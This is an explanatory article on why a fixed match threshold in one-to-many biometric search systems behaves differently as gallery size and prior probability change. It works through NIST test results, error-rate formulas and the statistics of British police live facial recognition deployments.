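# Why a fixed model confidence threshold can mislead in large-scale search deployments

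## How a search system turns scores into matches

A one-to-many search system compares one item with the entries in a database and reports those that resemble it closely enough. Police forces use such systems to identify faces in security footage, forensic laboratories use them to search databases of DNA profiles and fingerprints, and passport offices use them to find applicants who already hold a document under another name. Most of these systems give each comparison a score for resemblance and count it as a match if the score is at or above a cut-off.

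The operator or the supplier often sets the score cut-off for a match once and then keeps it. The same cut-off can be safe in one deployment and produce mostly false identifications in another, because the result also depends on how many entries the system searches, how likely the right entry is to be among them, which people the entries represent and how good the input is.

### One probe, N comparisons

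A search system compares a probe, the item to identify, with a gallery of N enrolled entries. Much of the public testing of such systems is done by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on images the companies have not seen. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives a toy example of a search in a gallery of fourteen people.

The algorithm first turns the probe photograph into a template, a compact set of features that a neural network extracts from the face. Templates in NIST's tests ran from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, in formats that only their developers can read. The gallery already holds a template for everyone enrolled. In the simplest design, the algorithm compares the probe's template with each of the N stored ones and sorts the resulting N similarity scores from high to low. In the toy search, Pat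 comes first with 3.142, followed by Bob (2.998), Ben (1.602) and Zeke (0.707). Some products instead use an index to skip most of the comparisons, and some adjust scores to the size of the gallery, a practice that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) mention in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

Two settings then determine the candidate list. The threshold, T, is the lowest score the system reports as a match, and the other setting is the maximum number of entries to return. With T at 3.0, the toy search returns only Pat. With T at 2.9, it returns Pat and Bob, at most one of whom is the person in the photograph. With T at zero, it returns as many names as the operator asked for. The ranking doesn't show whether the person is in the gallery, because some entry always ranks first. A low score is often inconclusive too, because NIST points out that both different faces and poor images of the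 same face produce low scores.

Each developer chooses its own score scale. Some algorithms score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). A threshold therefore applies to only one algorithm, and often to only one version of it. A score is not the probability of a match, even when it runs from 0 to 1.

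Unlocking a phone with a face is one-to-one verification, which works the same way but without the search. The user implicitly claims to be the owner, so the phone compares the new template with the owner's stored one and checks whether the score reaches T. The characteristic security error is a false match, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, quotes Apple's figure for Face ID, about one in 1,000,000, and its warning that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

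### How testers count the errors

To measure an FMR, a tester collects pairs of photographs of different people, runs the algorithm on each pair and divides the number of scores at or above T by the number of pairs. NIST recommends pairing people of the same sex, age and ethnicity. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), allows a tester to compare every probe with every other person's stored entry, so a thousand volunteers with one probe and one entry each yield 999,000 comparisons between different people. Those comparisons are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

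A search needs different counts, because its outcome is a list. Testers run two kinds of search and keep them apart. In a mated search the probe's true match is in the gallery. In a non-mated search it is not, and the right answer is an empty list. Each kind has its own error rate:

- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one entry at or above the threshold.
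- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of mated searches that fail to return the true match under the rule in force, either because its score is below T or because it ranks too low to make the list.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) depends on the number of people enrolled (N) and the score threshold (T). The false negative identification rate (FNIR) depends on N, T and the number of ranks the operator looks at. ISO/IEC require testers to declare all three values. They also require tests to include people who are not enrolled, because testers can't measure FPIR without them. A tester short of volunteers can enrol everyone except one person, search for that person, and repeat this for each volunteer.

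Many academic tests have run only mated searches, in which the person searched for is in the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) calls this bad practice, partly because developers can game the test if they know a match always exists, and partly because few real galleries, apart from cases like a cruise ship's passenger list, contain everyone who might be searched for. NIST set aside 331,254 people for non-mated searches and ran these alongside 154,549 mated searches, against galleries of up to 12 million people.

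An invented example shows how lowering one of the two rates can raise the other. A system searches the same gallery with ten probes, five of which have a true match there.

| Search | Score of the true match | Highest score of a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| B | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| C | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| D | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| F | none in gallery | 2.9 |
| G | none in gallery | 2.4 |
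| H | none in gallery | 2.1 |
| I | none in gallery | 1.7 |
| J | none in gallery | 1.2 |

Counting misses among A to E and false alarms among F to J, with no limit on the length of the list, gives:

| Threshold T | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3.0 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising T never increases FPIR and never reduces FNIR, but the trade-off between them varies a lot. Going from 2.0 to 2.5 removes two false alarms without losing any true matches. Going from 3.0 to 3.5 loses two more true matches and removes no false alarms. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the true match in search E scores lower than the wrong entries in F, G and H.

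In Search E, with T at 2.0, the system returns a wrong person who scored 2.1 and withholds the right one, who scored 1.8. Testers count this as a miss. It doesn't count toward FPIR, which covers only non-mated searches, although the wrong person may face the same consequences as in a false alarm. FPIR also counts a search once whether it returns one wrong entry or twenty. NIST separately measures selectivity, the average number of wrong entries per non-mated search, because it determines how much work reviewers have.

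True and wrong scores also overlap at full scale. In the 2018 tests, an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu searched mugshots of 12 million people. With no threshold, it failed to put the true match first in 0.55% of mated searches. With a threshold strict enough that only one non-mated search in a thousand returned anyone, it missed 11.1%. Algorithms have improved since then. Grother and colleagues found that the best two missed between 3% and 5% under that strict setting. These misses come largely from old or poor photographs, which can score as low as photographs of twins and lookalikes.

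### Three uses of the same algorithm

How far up to push T depends on what the search is for, and NIST distinguishes three uses.

In positive identification, such as at a gym door or a cruise ship gangway, a person who walks up to the camera is implicitly claiming to be enrolled. Most searches are mated, so the correct result is usually one name. The operator sets the threshold T high for security, because a stranger who matches any enrolled person gets in. Staff step in when the system fails to recognise someone.

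In negative identification, the assumption is that the person is not in the database. Someone who applies for a driving licence implicitly claims not to hold one already under another name, and someone who passes a camera linked to a watchlist of deportees is presumed not to be on it. Most searches are non-mated, so the correct result is usually an empty list. T has to be high here too, this time to limit the number of false alarms. NIST gives the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour. Such an office might set its threshold to match its staffing, at an FPIR of 0.024. If almost all the applicants are honest, that produces about 240 false alarms a day, which take 24 hours to review.

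The third use is investigation, for instance with a photograph from a crime scene. No one is making a claim, and the investigator wants leads. NIST sets the threshold to zero for this use, so the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, say the top 50, for a person to examine. A true match with a low score still reaches the examiner if it ranks high enough. But every non-mated search also returns a full list of wrong people, so FPIR is 100% however good the algorithm is. ISO/IEC instead call FPIR "not a meaningful metric" for systems that always return a fixed number of candidates. On either view, an investigator cannot infer from receiving a list that the culprit is on it.

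Fingerprint searches also work this way. NIST's test of marks from crime scenes requires each algorithm to return 100 candidates from a gallery of more than 1.5 million people and reports misses regardless of score. If the person who left the mark is not in the gallery, all 100 candidates are wrong.

### Prior odds and the weight of a match

How often searches are non-mated affects how to interpret a match, as well as staffing. NIST notes that the probability of a true match being in the gallery is low for a watchlist and may be high for a hotel room theft that looks like an inside job, where the gallery might be the staff. This is the prior probability, or how probable a hypothesis is before anyone considers the match. The match adds a separate quantity, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if two items share a source than if they do not.

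Bayes's rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 1/100 is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here "posterior" means after taking the evidence into account. Suppose a car scrapes a gatepost and leaves blue paint, and the gate's owner suspects a neighbour whose car is blue. The paint is certain to be blue if the neighbour's car did it, and has a one in ten chance of being blue if another car did, because one car in ten is blue. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10.

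On a private lane where only two cars passed that night, the neighbour's and one other, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The paint raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. On a busier road where 100 cars passed, each equally likely to have done it, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The same paint raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, so the neighbour is very probably innocent even though the evidence is just as strong.

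A search threshold alone does not tell a user how likely a match is to be correct. Guidance usually gives a number for a single comparison, either a score or a false match rate (FMR). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives an FMR of 0.000001 as the default in NIST's one-to-one rankings. That figure describes the risk fairly directly for a phone, which makes one comparison per attempt. In a search, someone who passes a camera runs the risk that any one of N comparisons reaches the threshold T. A police officer with a match needs to know the share of hits that are correct, which also depends on the prior probability.

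NIST quotes the US Federal Trade Commission as saying that the facial recognition system in Rite Aid's pharmacies "generated thousands of false-positive matches". Calculating that total from the false match rate (FMR) also requires the size of the gallery and the number of shoppers the cameras scanned.

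## How false matches grow with the size of the gallery

Each name a store adds to its watchlist gives the system another chance to falsely match a shopper who is not on it. If the comparisons are independent, the false match rate (FMR) determines how fast this risk grows.

### From one comparison to N

A comparison between two different people stays below the threshold T with probability 1 − FMR. Two independent comparisons both stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)², and N comparisons with probability (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case at least one wrong entry reaches T, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is

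FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

This is the binomial model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which also gives a shortcut for cases where N × FMR is well below 1:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

The shortcut slightly overestimates the probability as the product grows. In a toy example from NIST, 20,000 entries and an FMR of 1 in 100,000 give 0.20 by the shortcut and 0.18 by the full formula. A product above 1 can't be a probability, but it is still the average number of wrong entries that reach T in a non-mated search, even if the comparisons are not independent.

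The table shows searches of increasingly large galleries by an algorithm whose threshold gives an FMR of one in a million. The last column shows the FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% at each gallery size.

| Gallery size N | Average wrong entries per non-mated search | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
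| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% | 1 in 12 billion |

A company that tries the system on a gallery of 1,000 staff sees one false alarm in a thousand non-mated searches and may reasonably call it accurate. At the same threshold, practically every non-mated search of a national collection of 12 million mugshots returns false matches, a dozen on average. Half of non-mated searches already raise a false alarm when the gallery reaches about 693,000 entries.

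The last column comes from solving the formula for FMR:

FMR = 1 − (1 − FPIR)^(1/N) ≈ FPIR ÷ N

For 12 million entries and an FPIR of 0.1%, the required FMR is about 8 in 100 billion, some 12,000 times stricter than one in a million. Real systems work in this range. NIST estimated the FMR behind one of its results in a footnote to its 2019 report. The gallery held 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, so 331,254 non-mated searches made 8.6 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, they produced about 828 false positives, or roughly 1 in 10 billion comparisons. NIST calculated this FMR from a measured FPIR, so the agreement confirms the scale of the number but doesn't independently test the formula. The footnote also shows that N has to count photographs, not people, where a system stores several per person and compares the probe with each.

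Such a rate is hard to measure directly. At 1 in 12 billion, a tester needs about 120 billion comparisons to see ten false matches. Pairing half a million people with one another produces roughly that many. A supplier that pairs 10,000 people gets only 50 million comparisons, which provide almost no evidence of how the algorithm will behave at national scale.

The same arithmetic applies to any model that scores pairs, not just face recognition models. Suppose a hospital checks each new patient against 2 million records with a model that wrongly links one pair in 100,000. Each search then returns 20 wrong records on average. A platform that compares 10 million uploads a day with a list of 500,000 banned images makes 5 trillion comparisons a day. At an FMR of one in a billion, that produces about 5,000 false matches daily.

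### Why the threshold has to rise

To hold FPIR steady while the gallery grows, an operator has to lower the FMR, and with a given algorithm that means raising T. How far depends on how quickly high scores between different people thin out. A common simplification is an exponential tail, in which each step up the score scale divides the number of remaining scores by the same factor:

FMR(T) = C × e^(−λT)

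Here C is a constant and λ sets how steeply the tail falls. If the gallery becomes k times larger, the new threshold T′ has to keep the product of gallery size and FMR where it was:

kN × C × e^(−λT′) = N × C × e^(−λT)

N and C cancel, which leaves

T′ = T + ln(k) ÷ λ

So multiplying the gallery size by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the threshold needed to keep the expected number of false matches constant. Suppose raising T by 1 divides the FMR by 10, which makes λ about 2.3. Doubling the gallery then adds 0.3 to the threshold, and a gallery ten times larger adds 1. This slow growth would be harmless if all true matches scored far above T.

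Suppose that a score of 6 on the same scale corresponds to a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, and that true match scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Gallery size N | T needed for an FPIR of 0.1% | True matches that score below T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 9.0 | 0.6% |
| 12 million | 10.1 | 2.5% |

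When the gallery first grows a hundredfold, the search loses about one true match in a thousand. The last increase is only twelvefold but loses nearly two in a hundred, because by then the threshold has moved into the range where many true matches lie.

For an annex to its demographic study, NIST ran the same non-mated searches against galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people and averaged the scores at each rank. As the model predicts, the larger gallery tended to give higher scores, because it contained more people who resembled the probe.

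The highest wrong scores, though, don't thin out as steadily as an exponential tail. NIST found that as the threshold rose, the miss rate of NEC's algorithms stayed fairly flat until only about 1 in 400 non-mated searches gave a false alarm, then climbed fast. These scores come from twins, siblings, lookalikes and people enrolled twice under different names, and raising T a little does not remove them.

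NIST tested the effect of twins by enrolling 640,000 mugshots plus a photograph of one twin from each of a set of pairs, then searching for the other twin. The enrolled twin very often scored above even a threshold that allows only one false alarm per thousand ordinary searches. Fraternal twins of different sexes were the main exception. NIST estimated that its mugshot collection of 12.3 million people included hundreds of thousands of twins. As a gallery covers more of a population, it becomes more likely to include a twin or sibling of someone who isn't enrolled, and a single average FMR does not capture the resulting growth in false alarms.

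### What the higher threshold costs

Without a threshold, gallery size has little effect on the miss rate. In NIST's 2019 report, the most accurate algorithm, from NEC, failed to put the true match first in 0.26% of mated searches of 640,000 people and in 0.31% of searches of 12 million. NIST describes this growth as a power law in which the miss rate is proportional to N^b, where N is the gallery size and b is around 0.06 for some of the better algorithms. With that exponent, a gallery about 19 times larger has a miss rate about 1.2 times higher, which matches NEC's results.

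At a threshold strict enough for an FPIR of 0.1%, the best NEC algorithm missed 5.8% of true matches in a gallery of 12 million people that held only each person's latest photograph. When the gallery held all 26.1 million photographs, the lowest miss rate was 7.9%, and seven of the nine leading algorithms that NIST plotted missed more than 10%.

On the invented scale, the highest wrong score in a search of 12 million entries is usually around 7, the point at which N × FMR equals 1. A true match that scores 9 beats all the wrong entries in about 99 searches out of 100. But T has to be 10.1 to keep false alarms to one search in a thousand, so the system withholds that true match even when it ranks first. About 0.08% of true matches fail to rank first, while 2.5% fall below the threshold. An operator who sees a figure like the 0.08% in a brochure and then runs the system with a strict threshold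 will miss many more people than expected.

Those NIST results date from algorithms submitted in 2018, and the gap has since shrunk a great deal for good photographs. By March 2023, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the best algorithm in NIST's test missed 0.10% of true matches at rank one among 12 million people and 0.12% at an FPIR of 0.3%. That FPIR is three times the 0.1% used in the 2019 figures, but this difference is far too small to explain the improvement. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* gives NEC an accuracy of 99.88% against 12 million mugshots in January 2024, a miss rate of 0.12%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC's algorithms a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1% in July of that year.

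The latest round, from August 2026, changed the order of the suppliers more than the overall picture. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes narrowing gaps between them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one against 12 million people, and over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border photographs. The announcement gives no miss rates, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many people a strict threshold would miss.

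Searches can still fail when the input photograph is difficult. In June 2026 Grother showed results from a test in which NIST enrolled his own 2004 portrait alongside 12 million other people and searched for him with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs taken up to 17 years later, and one in full profile, returned the portrait at rank one with a high score. With one harder photograph, he was outside the top 50 candidates, and with another, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. With a third, he ranked first, but with a weak score that a strict threshold would exclude.

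The penalty also depends on how much information each probe carries, as iris recognition shows. In NIST's (2026) results for one iris algorithm, updated in May, searches with both eyes in a gallery of 500,000 people missed 0.37% of true matches at rank one, 0.51% at an FPIR of 1% and 0.61% at an FPIR of 0.1%. Searches with one eye, in a gallery of a million irises from 500,000 people, missed 0.83%, 1.2% and 11.3% by the same three measures. Lowering the FPIR from 1% to 0.1% raised misses by a fifth with two eyes and more than ninefold with one.

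Limiting false matches also raises miss rates in fingerprint searches, but less sharply. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports results for the supplier Innovatrics on prints of four fingers pressed down together. With the right hand alone, the algorithm missed 0.27% of searches at rank one and 1.2% at an FPIR of 0.1% or lower. With both hands, it missed 0.10% and 0.22%. A good enough algorithm can almost eliminate the increase. Neurotechnology reports missing 0.02% of searches with two index fingers against 1.6 million records, whether NIST allowed an FPIR of 1% or only 0.1%.

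Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, studied the same relation with synthetic data, which let them control how many independent features described each person. With ten features, the share of searches that put the true match first fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, from about 58% among 1,000 people to under 15% among 64,000. Adding features for the larger galleries offset the loss. The error curves for single comparisons did not change systematically with gallery size, and the same held for FaceNet, a neural network from Google, on mugshots of about 13,000 people. A supplier can therefore report the same one-to-one accuracy from a test on a thousand people as from one on a hundred thousand, and a buyer can't tell from that figure how well the system will search.

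### Where the formula fails

The binomial model assumes N separate, independent comparisons. Real searches violate this assumption in a few ways, with different consequences.

All the comparisons in a search share one probe, so they are never fully independent. In a customer database, a search for John Smith with a missing date of birth matches many records, while a search for a rare name matches none. Suppose the average FMR is one in a million and the gallery has a million entries, but all the false matches come from a tenth of the probes. Those probes return ten wrong entries each on average, and the others return none. FPIR is then about 10%, where the independence formula gives 63%, although the average is still one wrong entry per search. For the same average FMR, variation between probes always lowers FPIR, and N × FMR remains an upper limit on it. The false alarms fall repeatedly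 on the same people, and because false match rates also differ between groups, some groups may be overrepresented among them.

A second departure is score normalisation, in which the algorithm makes all the comparisons and then adjusts scores based on the other scores. NIST gives an example with a gallery of thirteen people. Normalisation changes the top three scores from 9.810, 6.626 and 6.023 to 10.000, 5.026 and 4.823, and leaves the other ten unchanged. With a threshold of 6, the search returns three people before normalisation and one after.

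Normalisation can stop FPIR from growing with the gallery. On the exponential model, the highest wrong score rises by ln(k) ÷ λ when the gallery becomes k times larger. An algorithm that estimates this level for each search and subtracts it from the scores keeps wrong entries in the same position relative to T, which has the same effect as raising the threshold automatically. According to NIST, most search algorithms follow the binomial model, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep FPIR constant as N grows. Its examples are a SenseTime algorithm whose FPIR grows in proportion to N and an NEC algorithm whose FPIR does not.

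The table at the start of this section is wrong for an algorithm with a flat FPIR, and an operator can enrol more people without changing T. But if the algorithm subtracts more from every score as N rises, including the scores of true matches, some true matches drop below the fixed threshold. The operator sees a steady number of false alarms and may not notice that misses are rising.

Other algorithms avoid comparing the probe with all N templates. They arrange the enrolled templates in an index, for example a graph in which each template links to similar ones. A search starts at one template, compares the probe with its neighbours, moves to the closest and repeats until no neighbour is closer to the probe than the current template. This is much faster. In the 2019 tests, an algorithm from the German company Dermalog searched 12 million templates in 850 microseconds on one processor core,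 less time than any other algorithm took to search 640,000. However, NIST found it much less accurate than the same company's slower version.

NIST's list of possible properties of such indexes includes a false positive rate that stays flat as the gallery grows. The more likely cause is another property on the list, that the score often depends on the gallery as well as on the two photographs. Skipping comparisons is probably not the cause, because an index that is good at finding the most similar entries will also find the lookalikes, and if it scores them as an exhaustive search would, it raises the same false alarms.

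An ordinary algorithm always gives the same two photographs the same score, but a gallery-dependent one can change the score when someone enrols or removes other people. A pair that scored below T in March may therefore reach it in June, even if the photographs, software and threshold are the same. Two police forces that run the same product on different galleries can't compare their scores. A one-to-one test of the product can't supply the FMR for the formula either, because a search calculates scores differently. NIST similarly warns that its iris scores for twins, which it obtained by enrolling all the images and searching for each one, are not truly one-to-one if the algorithm normalises scores or templates at enrolment.

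NIST describes the aim of threshold calibration as a table of the expected false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each combination of threshold T and gallery size N. If an algorithm follows the binomial model, one well-measured false match rate (FMR) curve is enough to fill in most of that table. If it does not, the tester has to run non-mated searches against a gallery of each size and count the false alarms, and anyone who later wants to reproduce a disputed score needs a copy of the gallery as it stood on the day of the search.

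## How the prior probability decides what a hit is worth

An operator can't work out what share of hits are correct from the false positive identification rate (FPIR) alone, even for the exact gallery in use, because that share also depends on how many of the searches had a true match in the gallery.

### The share of hits that are correct

Let π be the prior probability that the probe's true match is in the gallery. Out of many searches, a fraction π are then mated, and the system returns the true match in 1 − FNIR of these, where FNIR is the false negative identification rate. The other 1 − π are non-mated, and a fraction FPIR of them return someone anyway. Dividing correct hits by all hits gives

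share of hits that are correct = π(1 − FNIR) ÷ [π(1 − FNIR) + (1 − π)FPIR]

By Bayes's rule, a hit multiplies the prior odds, π ÷ (1 − π), by a likelihood ratio of (1 − FNIR) ÷ FPIR. With an FPIR of 0.1% and an FNIR of 5%, the likelihood ratio is 950 wherever the system runs, so any difference between deployments in the odds after a hit comes from π.

At a boarding gate, nearly everyone in the queue has a ticket, so the prior probability π might be 0.99. For a crime-scene photograph searched against a police gallery, suppose π is 0.3. On a shopping street, perhaps one passer-by in 10,000 is on the watchlist. In the last column, the threshold T and π stay the same but the gallery is ten times larger, which raises FPIR to about 1%.

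| Search | π | Correct hits, FPIR 0.1% | Correct hits, gallery ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding a flight | 0.99 | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| Crime-scene photograph | 0.3 | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Street watchlist | 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 0.9% |

Suppose a million people walk past street cameras and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The cameras flag 95 of those 100, but they also flag 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 people. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 hits are correct. As a rule of thumb, half the hits are correct when the share of people on the watchlist (π) is about equal to the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and most are wrong when π is smaller.

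The high share of correct hits at the boarding gate is a poor measure of security. NIST gives the example of a stowaway who boards without a ticket by matching someone on the passenger list. A person who tries this has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, which is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), even though only about one hit in 94,000 is false. False hits are rare at the gate because few people without tickets try to board.

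The last column assumes that a larger gallery leaves π unchanged, but this depends on whom the operator adds. If the street watchlist grows tenfold with people who are just as likely to walk past, π rises to 1 in 1,000 and the share of correct hits stays at 8.7%, although the cameras flag about 10,000 innocent people per million instead of 1,000. If the people added live at the other end of the country, π hardly changes and the share falls to 0.9%. To keep the share of correct hits the same with a tenfold larger gallery, π would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.81 for the crime-scene photograph and from 0.99 to about 0.999 at the boarding gate.

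The formula leaves out mated searches that return the wrong person. If a search that misses the true match returns a wrong entry as often as a non-mated search does, the denominator gains the term π × FNIR × FPIR. This term is negligible on the street, but at the boarding gate these errors outnumber the false hits on people without tickets by five to one, so about one hit in 16,000 is wrong instead of one in 94,000.

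The extra term also matters when an investigator sets the threshold to zero, which makes FPIR 100%. For the crime-scene photograph, the full formula then gives 28.5%, the share of all candidate lists that contain the true match.

### The probability for a particular entry

The share of correct hits is an average, while an investigator with one search in hand has N scores and often knows something about the people behind them. The posterior probability that entry j is the source of the probe is

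P(entry j is the source) = π_j LR_j ÷ (π_0 + Σ π_k LR_k)

Here π_j is the prior probability that entry j is the source, and LR_j is the likelihood ratio for that entry's score. The prior probability that the source is not in the gallery is π_0 = 1 − π. The sum runs over all N entries, including j, and π_0 and the N priors π_j add up to 1.

The term π_0 has no likelihood ratio because every likelihood ratio in the formula is relative to the hypothesis "not in the gallery". If nobody in the gallery is the source, all N scores come from comparisons between different people. If entry j is the source, only j's score comes from a same-person comparison. If the scores are independent, the other N − 1 have the same probability under both hypotheses and cancel out, which leaves LR_j.

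In a hypothetical example, police use a photograph to search a gallery of 1,000 people. They put the probability that the culprit is not in the gallery at 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 equally among the entries, so each has a prior of 0.0003. Entry A has a likelihood ratio of 100,000 and entry B has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. The other entries look so unlike the photograph that their ratios are close to zero.

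| Situation | A is the source | B is the source | Source not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entries, equal priors | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 entries, equal priors, same π_0 | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| 1,000 entries, B ten times likelier beforehand | 65% | 33% | 2% |

B might have a higher prior probability because he lives next door to the scene. A's score is the same in all three rows, so a system with a fixed threshold would report A each time without distinguishing between the rows.

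The formula for the share of correct hits is a special case. Suppose the system reports only that j reached T and no other entry did. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − FNIR) ÷ FMR for j, where FMR is the false match rate, and about FNIR for every other entry. With equal priors and FPIR equal to N × FMR, the posterior becomes the share of correct hits, including the extra term for mated searches that return the wrong person. Forensic statisticians use the same posterior formula for DNA databases, with a likelihood ratio of 1/p for a matching profile and zero for the rest. For face recognition, an operator first needs calibration data to convert scores into likelihood ratios.

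### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police forces use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers when one scores above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports both error rates for one such product. The test used video from five London police deployments in 2022, in which 401 extras and police cadets mixed with the crowd and were each asked to walk past the cameras ten times. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

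The laboratory measured false alerts against a list of 180,000 faces and scaled the rate down in proportion to N. Only three of the 401 people triggered any false alerts at that threshold, so the estimates are rough.

At these rates, if one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist of 18,000, 34% of alerts are correct. If a force cuts the list to 1,800 at random, π also falls tenfold and the share stays at 34%. If it instead removes only people who would never have come to the area, π stays the same and the share rises to 84%.

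Real deployments have done better than this. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment by London's main police force, all with a minimum threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 entries. The 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October covered about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. About 99.4% of alerts were therefore correct, counting the 50 or so that officers recorded as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong, the share would be 97.7%.

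Both quantities in the formula were far more favourable than in the street example above. The cameras found someone on the watchlist about once in every 1,600 faces, so π was at least 1 in 1,600, and about 1 in 1,450 if the system had the same miss rate as Corsight's. There was about one false alert per 270,000 faces. These records cannot show the true miss rate because they do not include people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

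The Metropolitan Police had reason to expect more false alerts than it recorded. According to Computer Weekly, the National Physical Laboratory's earlier test of NEC software found an FPIR of 1 in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6 with 10,000 faces on the list. With 18,000 faces on the list, the rate would be about 1 in 3,300. That would produce about 1,400 false alerts in 4.65 million faces, about 80 times the recorded number. The higher threshold of 0.64 would remove many of them, but how many is unclear. A system that only just met the College of Policing's suggested limit, an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, would have raised about 4,650 false alerts for the same 4.65 million faces, and 38% of its alerts would have been correct.

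The prior also varies by location. Cameras raised one alert per 1,460 faces in three deployments on Brixton Road, and one per 4,000 in four deployments at Oxford Circus. The threshold was the same and the watchlists were nearly the same. If the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the same at both sites, an alert at Oxford Circus is more likely to be false.

A British Transport Police trial at London railway stations is a more extreme example. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, they would have found about 200 people on the watchlist. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the final count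 at more than 500,000 faces, one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, none of them false. That record is also compatible with a system in which up to about 5% of alerts are false.

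| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Sussex, over three months | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

### Per face or per alert

The railway trial had a slightly lower rate of false alerts per face than the Metropolitan Police, yet its only alert was wrong. The two rates differ by the number of faces per alert:

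false alerts per alert = false alerts per face × faces per alert

On London's streets there were about 1,600 faces for every alert, so the false alert rate per face was about 1,600 times lower than the rate per alert. False alerts per face are (1 − π)FPIR, which is close to FPIR when π is small. False alerts per alert are 1 minus the share of correct hits, so they also depend on the prior.

The Metropolitan Police calculate the false alert rate for live facial recognition as a share of faces scanned rather than of alerts. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August 2026, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a "False Alert Rate" of 0.028%, but 17% of the alerts were false. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), which announced the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, gives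 a rate of 0.0003%, from ten false alerts in more than three million faces.

The per-face rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to walk down the street. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on the technology, makes this case in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, arguing that the media overlook the benefit that officers don't stop or interfere with anyone else. But the rate doesn't measure whether the cameras find anybody, and a threshold too high for any face to reach would bring it to zero. Critics also see the large number of faces scanned, which is the rate's denominator, as part of the harm. Big Brother Watch (2025) called it "alarming" that police cameras had scanned over three million people in London in a year.

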